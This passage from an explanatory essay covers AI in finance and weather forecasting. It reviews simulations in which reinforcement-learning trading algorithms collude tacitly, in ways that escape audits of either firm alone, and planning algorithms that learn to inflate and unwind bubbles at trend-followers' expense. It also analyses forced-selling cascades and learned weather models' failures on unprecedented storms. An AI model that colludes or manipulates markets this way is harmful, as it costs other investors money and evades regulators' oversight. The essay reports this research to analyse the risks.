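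As with the ten banks, an audit of either algorithm alone would probably miss the arrangement, because the algorithm's table contains nothing about the other speculator. Auditors can detect it by forcing an unusual order and watching the response, but only if they can run both firms' algorithms together.

### Collusion through bad experiences

In noisy markets the algorithms also traded less than competitors would, but for a cruder reason. A large order can lose a lot of money when a burst of noise trading pushes the price the wrong way. After such a loss, the algorithm lowers its estimate of what large orders are worth and stops placing them, so it doesn't find out that the loss was bad luck. After a lucky profit, it repeats the order, and later results bring the estimate back down. The algorithms therefore end up undervaluing large orders, which Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning". The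 researchers call collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence" and collusion through over-pruning "artificial stupidity".

The forced-order test distinguishes the two. In the noisy market, the speculator that had to place a larger order earned more at the other's expense, and afterwards neither changed its behaviour. Making the speculators more patient, by raising the discount factor, strengthened collusion in the quiet market, where the threat of a future price war sustains it, but had almost no effect in the noisy one.

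It is debatable whether this is collusion. The paper's definition requires profits above the competitive level and the option of a profitable deviation that would hurt the others, but it doesn't require agreement or punishment. A lawyer might say that these speculators are simply bad at trading, in a way that happens to benefit them both. Other investors lose money either way. In one noisy market, each speculator earned about 54 a round, while information-insensitive investors lost 88 in total and noise traders lost 20.

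The over-pruning route depends heavily on the learning rate. Across the settings the researchers tried in the noisy market, Δ ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9. It was lowest when the learning rate was close to zero, which made the algorithm average over many results. A firm can also make more money by learning carefully when its rival does not, which ought to make the arrangement unstable.

Dou and colleagues argue that it may survive anyway. If every firm upgrades, all of them earn less. And when the researchers let the algorithms choose their own learning rates, the algorithms settled on high ones. That second result is hard to extend to real firms, where engineers choose the learning rate and can test a lower one in an afternoon.

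The paper's theory predicts that adding speculators should weaken this kind of collusion, but in the noisy simulations Δ rose as their number grew. The paper describes these results as consistent. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to rely on the finding that two algorithms can drift into cautious trading than on any claim about how the effect changes with the number of firms.

Both routes are difficult for regulators. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for an ECB conference, points out that authorities have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, because they assumed people could hardly sustain it otherwise. The simulated speculators left no such evidence, and Goldstein suggests the legal approach may have to change for markets where algorithms trade.

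### Why the fund investors all leave

Collusion makes trading more expensive, but the market continues to work. The same flaw in learning can do more damage in a fund, where a wave of withdrawals may make the fund collapse. Anand and colleagues attribute their Q-learning investors' withdrawals from a sound fund to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

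A small example shows how little bad luck it takes. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying invested pays 1.5 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. Staying invested is the better choice because it pays 1.2 on average. Each round has no effect on later ones, so γ is zero and the update simplifies to Q ← Q + α[r − Q].

Suppose α is 0.2 and the algorithm starts with the correct values, 1 for redeeming and 1.2 for staying. A single default cuts the value of staying to 1.2 + 0.2 × (0 − 1.2) = 0.96. That is below 1, so the algorithm redeems in the next round. It updates only the value of the action it takes, so the value of staying remains 0.96 until it explores.

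A run of good results does little to keep an algorithm from giving up the better choice. The value of staying can never rise above 1.5, and two defaults in a row would bring even 1.5 down to 0.96. With a one-in-five chance of default, two in a row first occur after 30 rounds on average. An algorithm that started with correct values will therefore give up the better choice within about 30 rounds on average, and often sooner.

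Continued exploration would correct the error, since one good result raises the estimate from 0.96 back to about 1.07. A lower learning rate would mostly prevent it, because at α = 0.01 the estimate would rarely stray more than 0.1 from its true value. The error in this example therefore comes as much from how people configure the algorithm as from Q-learning itself.

Like the speculators in the noisy market, which avoided large orders, these investors avoid staying in the fund because the algorithm stops trying actions that have gone badly. The consequences are opposite because the markets differ. A speculator that trades less leaves more profit for the other speculator, while an investor that redeems gives up a better return and, if the fund is weaker, can help bring it down. Anand and colleagues therefore call the investors' outcome "lose-lose".

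Language models in the same game don't update on the payoffs they receive, so a default has no lasting effect on them. They disagree at intermediate levels of fund strength for a different reason. Below one threshold the fund fails whatever its investors do, and above another it survives even if all of them redeem. Between the two, each investor does best by doing what the others do. Economic theory allows for everyone staying or everyone redeeming, and doesn't predict which will happen.

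To see how the models chose, the researchers used a language model to read each investor's written reasoning and record what that investor expected the others to do. The models' expectations differed, but the share that expected others to stay increased as the fund got stronger, and redemptions fell accordingly. A model's written reasoning may not faithfully describe how it reached its answer, but the match with the models' actual choices makes it more plausible that their expectations influenced those choices.

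Private signals helped because they gave each model a basis for its expectation. If I receive slightly bad news about a fund and know that you received your own slightly different reading of it, I can guess that yours was probably bad too. A report that everyone shares gives no such hint about which of the two outcomes to expect.

Real investors nearly always have somewhat different information, so the version of the game without signals probably overstates how much language models would disagree in practice. That version would be more realistic if many of the models read the same news through the same data service.

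### Planning against trend-followers

The algorithms discussed so far only react. They look up the current state, act and correct one entry. In a study Goldstein calls work in progress, Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since tested algorithms with a planning module, which predicts how an action will change the conditions for later ones. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a talk given in March, describes the study's market. Informed speculators trade alongside positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every mispricing.

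As a hypothetical example, suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $104. Speculators who only trade on the news buy as the price rises, at an average of $102, and make $2 a share. If they keep buying together until the price reaches $106, they pay $103 on average. Trend-followers notice the rise and push the price to $110. The speculators then sell as the price falls back to $104, at an average of $107, and make $4 a share. The trend-followers are left with shares they bought for up to $110.

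Dou gives two reasons why such a plan should fail. First, once the price reaches $110, each speculator would rather sell immediately than wait its turn, even though all of them liked the plan at the start. Second, the others can punish a speculator that sells early only weakly, because if the bubble never grows, they have no large profit to withhold from it.

The planning algorithms overcame both obstacles in the simulations. They used what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate version of the strategy in the quiet market, again without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they learned to create bubbles and also to drive prices below fair value. Goldstein describes the end of a bubble as a crash-like reversal, as the speculators unwind their positions together. Such a fall could also force funds that trade with borrowed money to sell.

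This result is more serious than the earlier one, in which collusion kept prices from moving as far as they should. Here the price overshoots and then collapses, which hurts anyone who has to trade in the meantime. The effect depends on having enough trend-followers to exploit.

Those trend-followers could also be algorithms. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a simulated auction in which all the traders were language models, and found that the models predicted recent price movements would continue. Changing the models' instructions made the resulting bubbles considerably larger or smaller. No trader there was trying to exploit this tendency, so whether planning algorithms could profit from language models in this way remains untested.

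Brunnermeier (2026) worries in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI agents can learn how humans respond, while humans cannot reliably predict the agents. Goldstein is more optimistic and expects human traders to stay in the market because they have sources of information that algorithms lack.

### How far the simulations carry over

Goldstein thinks that experiments on algorithms largely escape the usual doubt about laboratory studies, which is that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. He is right that algorithms don't have this problem, but a larger one is whether the algorithms, market and training in the simulation resemble the real ones.

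The algorithms are far simpler than those a large trading firm would use, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that firms may not rely on Q-learning alone. Better algorithms might affect the two routes to collusion differently. Giving the speculators more information, such as longer price histories, strengthened collusion by price trigger, so better algorithms might make that problem worse. Over-pruning and the hot stove effect are failures to learn properly, and should shrink as firms improve their methods.

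Training time is an objection that is harder to answer. At one round per second during American trading hours, a market would need more than three years to complete 20 million rounds and about 8,500 years to complete 50 billion. At one round per millisecond, it would need less than a day for 20 million and about eight and a half years for 50 billion. The simulated market also keeps the same participants and the same distribution of values throughout, while a real one would have changed many times.

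Firms could shorten the process by training algorithms in their own simulators. But an algorithm trained that way learns to respond to its owner's guess about how competitors behave, and may never have interacted with a rival's actual system. Its first interaction with one would be a distribution shift. The experiments provide little evidence about that interaction, because their algorithms learn together from the first round.

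The baseline experiments also give both speculators the same algorithm with the same settings. When Dou and colleagues paired algorithms with different learning rates, substantial collusion remained in most combinations. They did not test the usual threat to a cartel in real markets, which is a firm with a completely different approach that enters and takes the profit the others are leaving behind.

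The redemption game gives investors only two choices and an immediate payoff. A real investor would see very few fund failures in a lifetime of trading. An algorithm that decides on redemptions would have to learn mostly from historical or simulated data, so whoever chose the data would also determine how many failures it was trained on.

Direct evidence from securities markets would settle more than further simulations could. Goldstein says researchers run experiments partly because they lack data on which traders use which algorithms. Reinforcement learning has reached the market, since the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but his remark is no substitute for trading records.

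The best field evidence on collusion that the paper cites is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which linked pricing algorithms to prices above the competitive level. Fuel retailers can read their rivals' prices off roadside signs, but speculators have to infer their rivals' orders from a noisy market price. The study makes algorithmic collusion more believable in general, but it doesn't show that it happens in share trading.

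A regulator with access to each firm's orders could look for the price-trigger pattern directly. If the pattern is present, several firms' algorithms should trade more aggressively for a short time after an unusual price move with no news behind it, then stop doing so. A larger move should not provoke a larger response. Over-pruning would be harder to detect, because it produces no reaction to observe and looks much like ordinary caution.

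Researchers have begun to measure similarity in real portfolios. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports on a study by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of nearly one million institutional fund holdings. Portfolios grew more alike as AI spread through the industry, especially at firms that used it most. Funds that analyse the same data in similar ways will often pick the same shares, so this similarity isn't evidence of collusion. But funds that hold the same shares may also have to sell them at the same time.

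## How automated selling feeds on itself

Funds that own the same shares can push one another into selling even if none of them uses machine learning. A limit on borrowing is enough to cause this, because when prices fall, each fund has to sell to stay within its limit, and those sales lower prices further. The size of the fall depends on how much the funds have to sell and how much each sale moves the price.

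### The arithmetic of forced sales

A fund has leverage of 5 when it holds $5 of assets for every $1 that belongs to its investors. It has borrowed the other $4, and its lenders or its own risk rules cap the ratio.

A fund with assets of 100, debts of 80 and 20 of its investors' money has leverage of 100/20, or 5. If its shares fall by 1%, the assets are worth 99. The debt is still 80, so the investors' money shrinks to 19 and leverage rises to 99/19, or about 5.2. To get back to 5, the fund can hold only 5 × 19 = 95, so it sells 4 and repays debt with the proceeds. In general, a fund that keeps its leverage at *L* has to sell *L* − 1 for every 1 it loses.

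Now suppose that each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%. Selling 4 units takes off another 0.4%, which causes a new loss and a new sale. Each round is 0.4 times the size of the one before, and this ratio is the feedback factor, *k*. Adding up all the rounds after a 1% shock gives

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k),

or about 1.7%. The total rises steeply as *k* approaches 1:

| Price fall per unit sold | Feedback factor *k* | Total fall after a 1% shock |
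|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | about 1.7% |
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.25% | 1 | the sum has no limit |

Adding more funds has the same effect. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05%, a single fund turns a 1% shock into a fall of 1.25%. Four identical funds sell 16 units in total in the first round, so *k* is 0.8 and the price falls by 5%. A fifth fund brings *k* to 1.

The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that every sale moves the price by the same amount. In practice, bargain hunters may start buying after a large fall, or frightened buyers may stop. The formula also leaves out the fund's shrinking size. After the first sale the fund holds 95, so it loses 0.38 in a further fall of 0.4%, and the next sale is slightly smaller than the formula implies. Even when *k* reaches 1, the selling ends once the funds run short of shares or new buyers appear.

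Real funds also keep some distance from their limits, so a 1% fall may cause no forced sales, while a 5% fall takes many funds past their limits at once. Lenders can add to the pressure to sell by demanding more collateral when prices swing widely.

Time doesn't appear in the formula, so the total is the same whether a round takes a month or a millisecond. But speed can change the price impact. A fund that sells within a minute instead of over a week has to take whatever bids are there, because other buyers have little time to arrive.

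### August 2007: funds with similar portfolios

The quant meltdown of August 2007 resembled the example with several funds. The worst-hit funds were market-neutral. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold an equal amount of borrowed shares that the models rated as expensive, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. In the week of 6 August, some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds made record losses. Press reports the following week put their losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%. Yet the overall stock market moved little on the Tuesday and Wednesday, when the heavy losses began.

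Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that one large sale set off the others. On their account, a fund or a bank's trading desk quickly sold a market-neutral portfolio, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against, so these funds lost money. Many then cut their own positions to reduce risk, which moved the same prices further.

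Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they calculated how a simple strategy would have done. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best, with larger positions in the shares that had moved most. It lost 1.16% on the Tuesday, 2.83% on the Wednesday and 2.86% on the Thursday. Judged by the strategy's 2006 results, that three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations from normal. On the Friday the strategy gained 5.92%.

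The Friday rebound is good evidence of forced selling, because a hurried sale depresses prices mainly while it lasts, whereas news that changed what the companies were worth would have moved their prices for longer. A fund with $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, which the paper describes as possible for some broker-dealers, would have lost about 27% of its capital over the three days. If it cut its positions to survive that loss, it missed part of the rebound.

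Competition had pushed funds towards higher leverage. The test strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007, and Khandani and Lo argue that funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. A fund that raised its leverage from 5 to 8 would have to sell $7 of assets instead of $4 for every $1 it lost to keep its leverage at the new level.

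In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades on American exchanges. They found signs that the selling had begun in July and dated one early burst to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August. They concluded that market makers withdrew some of their capital from 8 August. If so, each sale moved prices more when the funds were selling most. Both papers rely on simulated strategies, and Khandani and Lo warn that their explanation is tentative.

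### May 2010: selling a share of the volume

Trading volume was part of the feedback loop in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures markets.

At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous about Greek debt, a large investor started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas and quotes the official description of its program. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

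CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explained that the investor's program sold more as trading volume rose. Such a rule can make sense, because a busy market can usually absorb larger sales, but it goes wrong when the volume comes from traders passing the same contracts around. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, and they soon started selling too.

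The 9% rule has its own feedback factor. If every contract the program sold changed hands five times in a minute, each contract sold would add 0.45 of a contract to the program's sales in the next minute. If every contract changed hands just over eleven times, the program would sell at least as much each minute as in the one before, even if nobody else brought new business to the market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures fell about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Traders who profit from gaps between related prices bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Then, in about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. By then, the price had fallen more than 5% in four and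 a half minutes, and the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Futures trading stopped for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted this account, under a headline suggesting that the hot-potato trading might be a distraction. The regulators' own figures partly support these doubts. In those 15 seconds the high-frequency traders bought slightly more than they sold, so their trades put no net downward pressure on the price. The burst could have made the investor's program sell more by inflating the volume, but at 9% of volume, 27,000 contracts would have added only about 2,400 to its sales, far fewer than the 35,000 it had already sold.

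Similar trading earlier in the afternoon may have mattered more. The high-frequency traders also joined the selling between 2:41 and 2:44, and by 2:45 they were no longer buying much of what others sold. The claim that they made the fall worse is easier to defend than the claim that their circular trading drove it.

### October 2025: liquidation by published rule

On 10 October 2025, automatic rules on cryptocurrency exchanges forced the sale of billions of dollars of positions. Most of these were perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset such as Bitcoin and never expire. Some exchanges let traders take positions worth up to 125 times their collateral, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

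Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, explains the mechanism with a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange might close the position, or liquidate it, after a 9% fall. If the price drops 12% at once, the exchange gets only $8,800 for the position. The loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the trader put up, and somebody else has to cover the difference.

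The exchange first draws on an insurance fund. If that runs out, it uses auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders who have made money from the fall. Most exchanges rank these traders by profit multiplied by leverage, a formula BitMEX introduced in 2016. Auto-deleveraging weakens the selling loop because the exchange matches losers directly with winners instead of selling into a falling market. But a trader who bet on a fall to protect other holdings can lose that protection during a crash.

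The crash followed President Trump's threat of 100% tariffs on China. Independent Reserve, an Australian exchange, reported that some market makers stopped trading during it. Estimates of the liquidations differ widely. Galaxy, an investment firm, put them at more than $19 billion in a day, and CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* gave $19–20 billion. The data company Amberdata counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it in 40 minutes. Amberdata's count can't cover the same trades as the higher ones, since CryptoSlate attributed more than $10 billion to a single exchange, Hyperliquid.

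The gap is hard to close because Binance, one of the largest exchanges, no longer publishes data on individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026). Outsiders can, however, check auto-deleveraging on Hyperliquid, which keeps a public record. Chitra found that the exchange closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports almost the same figure, $2.047 billion.

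Liquidation totals usually measure the size of the positions that exchanges closed, and none of these totals is the amount that traders lost. In Chitra's example, a $10,000 liquidation costs the trader about $1,000. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's commentary, nevertheless describes about $19.3 billion as "value destroyed". Its other figure, at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts, gives a better idea of how many people the crash affected.

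Hyperliquid's record also made it possible to estimate the feedback factor during the crash. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) multiplied how far each dollar of selling moved the price by how many dollars of further liquidations a given price move triggered. The result was roughly 0.1 to 0.2 throughout. By the formula above, forced sales on Hyperliquid made the initial shock only about 11% to 25% larger.

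The feedback was surprisingly small for the largest crash of its kind. Garcia Seuma attributes the crash's size to a large initial shock, the many positions in its path and the withdrawal of buyers. About 88% of the forced selling after the start of the crash happened within 30 minutes. Hyperliquid's backstop absorbed 63% of it without selling in the open market, which limited the feedback when it would have been strongest.

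The estimate comes from a single-author preprint and covers only one exchange, Hyperliquid. When liquidations on Binance pushed down the price of Bitcoin, prices on Hyperliquid fell too. A calculation based only on Hyperliquid's own sales would treat that fall as an outside shock, so the feedback factor for all exchanges combined could be higher.

Garcia Seuma also tested whether the formula could predict how bad a crash would be, using seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025. If it could, the actual amplification should have doubled when 1/(1 − *k*) doubled, giving a slope of 1 in the statistical test. The estimated slope was −0.24, with a range of −0.77 to 0.28. One reason was that the two parts of *k* tended to offset each other, because each dollar of selling usually moved the price less when many positions were close to liquidation. The formula explains how selling can spread, but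 a regulator could not use it to warn of a severe crash.

The damage outside crypto trading was limited. Wright, in *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age*, called the day a real-time stress test that the market broadly passed. Wright works for LMAX Group, which runs trading venues and has an interest in that conclusion. Galaxy attributed the losses mainly to falling prices and automatic closures, not excessive lending. But the service failed people trading on these exchanges when they most needed it.

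### Would machine learning make the loop stronger?

None of the three crashes required a learned model. The program in 2010 followed a fixed instruction, and the liquidations of 2025 followed rules that the exchanges had published. The funds in 2007 chose shares with statistical models, and some may have used machine learning, but Khandani and Lo attribute the losses mainly to the forced sale of similar portfolios and less to any fault in the algorithms.

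Several economists expect AI to make such episodes worse. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, warned in July that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information at once. Adrian, who leads the work on financial surveillance at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites IMF analysis showing that some AI-based funds adjust their portfolios much faster than traditional ones.

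Danielsson has argued for several years that AI could destabilise finance, in columns listed on Models and Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and financial stability*. One of them, VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* (February 2025), raises the prospect of "faster, more vicious financial crises". It recommends that authorities set up emergency lending that starts automatically, which makes sense if a crisis could be over before officials had time to meet.

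This fits Danielsson and Uthemann's earlier point that, on perhaps one day in a thousand, firms try to survive rather than earn a profit. On such a day, a firm that sells before the others gets a better price. If its systems can recognise trouble within seconds, waiting for a committee to decide will lose it money, and its rivals face the same choice.

AI could raise *k* in two ways. Faster selling leaves less time for buyers to arrive, so each unit sold moves the price further. And if more funds reach the same conclusion, a given fall triggers more sales. Either change could be dangerous in a market where *k* is already high, but would matter little where *k* is low.

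The opposing argument is that algorithms also buy when prices fall. The four funds that together turn a 1% shock into a 5% fall sell 16 units for each 1% drop. If another firm's algorithm buys 8 of those units because the price is below its estimate of their value, the market has to absorb only the other 8. This lowers *k* from 0.8 to 0.4 and the total fall from 5% to about 1.7%.

Khandani and Lo tested a strategy that bought the previous day's losers, providing a buyer for shares that others were selling. They suggest that the growth of such strategies may have helped make American share prices less volatile in the decade before 2007. Adrian agrees that AI-driven trading can lower costs and make markets more liquid in normal times, and that well-governed AI could make investors' decisions more diverse.

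The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether those buyers will still be there in a crisis. If the algorithm in the example stops buying, the total fall goes back to 5%. According to Khandani and Lo, market makers, whose capital had supported prices until then, cut back in August 2007 just as the funds needed buyers. An algorithm trained mostly on calm markets might keep buying too long and lose heavily, or its owner might switch it off. In either case, the market would have fewer buyers than a regulator would expect based on an ordinary month.

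Recent experiments give each side some support. In Anand and colleagues' simulated fund, all the Q-learning investors redeemed together, while language models made different choices from one another at intermediate levels of fund strength. Ouyang and Sui's language models predicted that recent price movements would continue, which would mean more selling in a falling market. Evidence from real markets is thinner. Meng and Chen found that fund portfolios have grown more alike, but this doesn't show that the funds would sell at the same time.

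Adrian's point about speed is also incomplete. His article gives no figures for how much faster the AI-based funds adjust, and fast adjustment could help in a crash if the funds were buying. Their effect depends on whether they sold as prices fell, how much they sold and how many others did the same.

The risk may be greater outside the big stock exchanges. In a June speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) pointed out that high-frequency traders in liquid markets already use machine learning heavily. He worried that the same speed could spread to assets that trade less often, where safeguards such as trading halts may be weaker. Each sale also moves prices more in such markets. In the leverage example, doubling the price impact from 0.1% to 0.2% tripled the total fall.

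According to the speech, generative AI also lets firms design and test strategies faster, and withdraw them faster when they perform poorly. This is useful to the firm, but if many of those strategies had been buying from forced sellers, withdrawing them quickly could cause a loss of market-making capital like the one in 2007, in much less time.

Investigators do not appear to have attributed any market-wide crisis to machine learning. Adrian describes AI's effect on markets so far as "evolutionary rather than disruptive", and he names no crash that it caused in either his article or his speech. The lack of such findings is only weak evidence that learned models have played no part in past crashes, because investigators rarely know which trader used which kind of model. Even on Hyperliquid, where researchers can trace each forced sale to an account, they cannot tell from the sale whether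 a person, a fixed rule or a learned model had opened the position.

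## How learned weather models work and where they fail

Unlike most trades, each weather forecast comes from a named model. Since forecasts don't affect the weather, a researcher can also run a new model on old data and compare it fairly with the model in use at the time.

In such comparisons, learned models now match or beat the best physical models on most ordinary measures. The main doubt is whether they can predict gray swans, which are events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contains no examples.

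### From observations to a starting state

Every forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites supply measurements, but only for scattered places and times. Forecasting centres fill the gaps through data assimilation, which combines new measurements with a short forecast from a few hours earlier.

Suppose the short forecast for a town is 10°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there shows 13°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best combination is

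estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast), where K = 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8.

This gives 12.4°C, with a typical error of about 0.9 degrees, smaller than either original error. A real system does the same for millions of quantities at once. A pressure reading from one ship also changes the estimated winds around the ship, because pressure and wind depend on each other.

The result is an analysis, a complete map of the atmosphere at one moment. Both physical and learned models usually start from an analysis, so cuts to observation networks can harm either kind of forecast.

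### Equations and examples

A physical model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so the model has to approximate their effects. These calculations require a supercomputer. Forecasts have improved steadily but slowly. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at about one extra day of useful forecast per decade.

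A learned model contains none of these equations. FourCastNet, an early one from the chip company Nvidia, describes the atmosphere with 20 quantities at each of about a million grid points, or some 20 million numbers in all. A neural network turns them into the same 20 million numbers for six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ).

Here *x* is the state of the atmosphere, *M* is the network and θ stands for its adjustable settings. In training, the network receives the weather at one moment in the past and predicts the weather six hours later. An algorithm compares the prediction with the record and changes θ slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats for other moments across several decades.

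Like GraphCast, FourCastNet makes longer forecasts by repeating this step, using each output as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 runs. Some models use twelve-hour steps. Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, has separate networks for six-hour and 24-hour steps.

An error in one forecast step affects all the later ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) had to add random noise to FourCastNet's training inputs to keep its forecasts from becoming unstable. But once trained, a learned model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a leading physical one, so a weather service can run much larger ensembles.

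### Why learned models still need physical ones

Measurements of past weather are incomplete, so most developers train their models on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation that runs one of the world's leading physical models. A reanalysis applies a single version of a physical model and its data assimilation system to decades of observations. Using a single version avoids the artificial jumps that would appear in an archive of daily analyses each time the centre upgraded its software. The training data typically run from 1979 to 2015 or 2017.

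ERA5 is not available in real time, so a learned model in daily use starts from a forecasting centre's latest analysis. Some developers also train their models further on recent analyses. The operational version of GraphCast, for example, was trained further on ECMWF's analyses for 2016–2021. A physical model therefore provides both the training examples and the starting state. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now emerging, but most learned models still depend on physical data assimilation.

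This dependence can pass on ERA5's errors to the models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) points out that ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. Even a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would forecast hurricanes that were too weak.

### Where learned models do better

Messori and colleagues cite two of the best-known results. GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later DeepMind model that produces an ensemble of forecasts, beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

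Learned models have had their clearest practical success in forecasting hurricane tracks. In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's cyclone model had a preliminary average track error of 165 nautical miles (about 305 km) at 120 hours, compared with 360 nautical miles (about 665 km) for the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American physical model. Few storms in a single season last long enough to test a five-day forecast, so the size of the gap could change from year to year. A paper in *Nature* in August 2026 put the gain at about one extra day of accuracy, roughly what physical models used to gain in a decade.

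Weather agencies already use these models operationally. The US National Hurricane Center uses DeepMind's forecasts, and NOAA, the American weather agency, runs learned models. ECMWF runs its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical one.

Sun and colleagues suggest why models learn a storm's track more easily than its strength. The track depends mostly on the large-scale winds around the storm, which are not rare even when the storm is. Its strength depends more on conditions near its centre, where a severe storm differs most from the weather in the training data.

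Messori and colleagues found the same division across 73 peer-reviewed comparisons of learned and physical forecasts of extreme weather. Learned models mostly did better on cyclone tracks and temperature extremes. The evidence on heavy rain was mixed, and physical models tended to better predict how intense an event would be.

### Hurricanes missing from the training data

Sun and colleagues created a gray swan to test FourCastNet. They removed from its 1979–2015 training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this threshold roughly separates Category 1 and 2 storms from Categories 3 to 5. They then retrained the network from scratch and had it forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

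The cut removed a quarter of the data, which might have weakened the model on its own. The researchers therefore trained another version on a dataset of the same size, from which they had removed ordinary moments instead of strong storms. They also trained each version five times from different random settings, so that the result would not depend on a single unlucky run.

Each version of the model produced 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in September 2023. The forecasts came from five networks, each run from 51 slightly different starting states. When the training data was complete or cut at random, almost all the forecasts showed pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, though about a day late. When the strong storms were removed from the training data, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, and none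 showed pressure below 980 hPa within five days. An emergency manager relying on those forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that they were unreliable.

The results for the other storms were similar. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the reduced data, the network predicted that it would weaken towards the range seen in training.

Ordinary tests would have missed the fault, because the version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

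The reduced data contained pressures as low as those in a Category 5 hurricane, because winter storms outside the tropics can reach them. These examples didn't help FourCastNet, which apparently needed examples of the same kind of storm. A hurricane gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Winter storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air and have a different wind pattern.

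Those examples could come from another ocean. The researchers trained one version without strong storms in the western Pacific and another without those in the North Atlantic. Each did much better on Category 5 storms in the region whose strong storms it had not seen than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the fully trained one.

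In a separate study, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of learning in a real event, the Dubai storm of 2024. The storm brought twice as much rain as any in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the data. A storm that breaks a local record may therefore be a much easier test for a global model than it appears, but a storm without precedent anywhere remains a serious test.

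It might seem that the network failed because it contains no physics, but the experiment gives only limited support to that idea. Away from the ground, the winds circling a hurricane should approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

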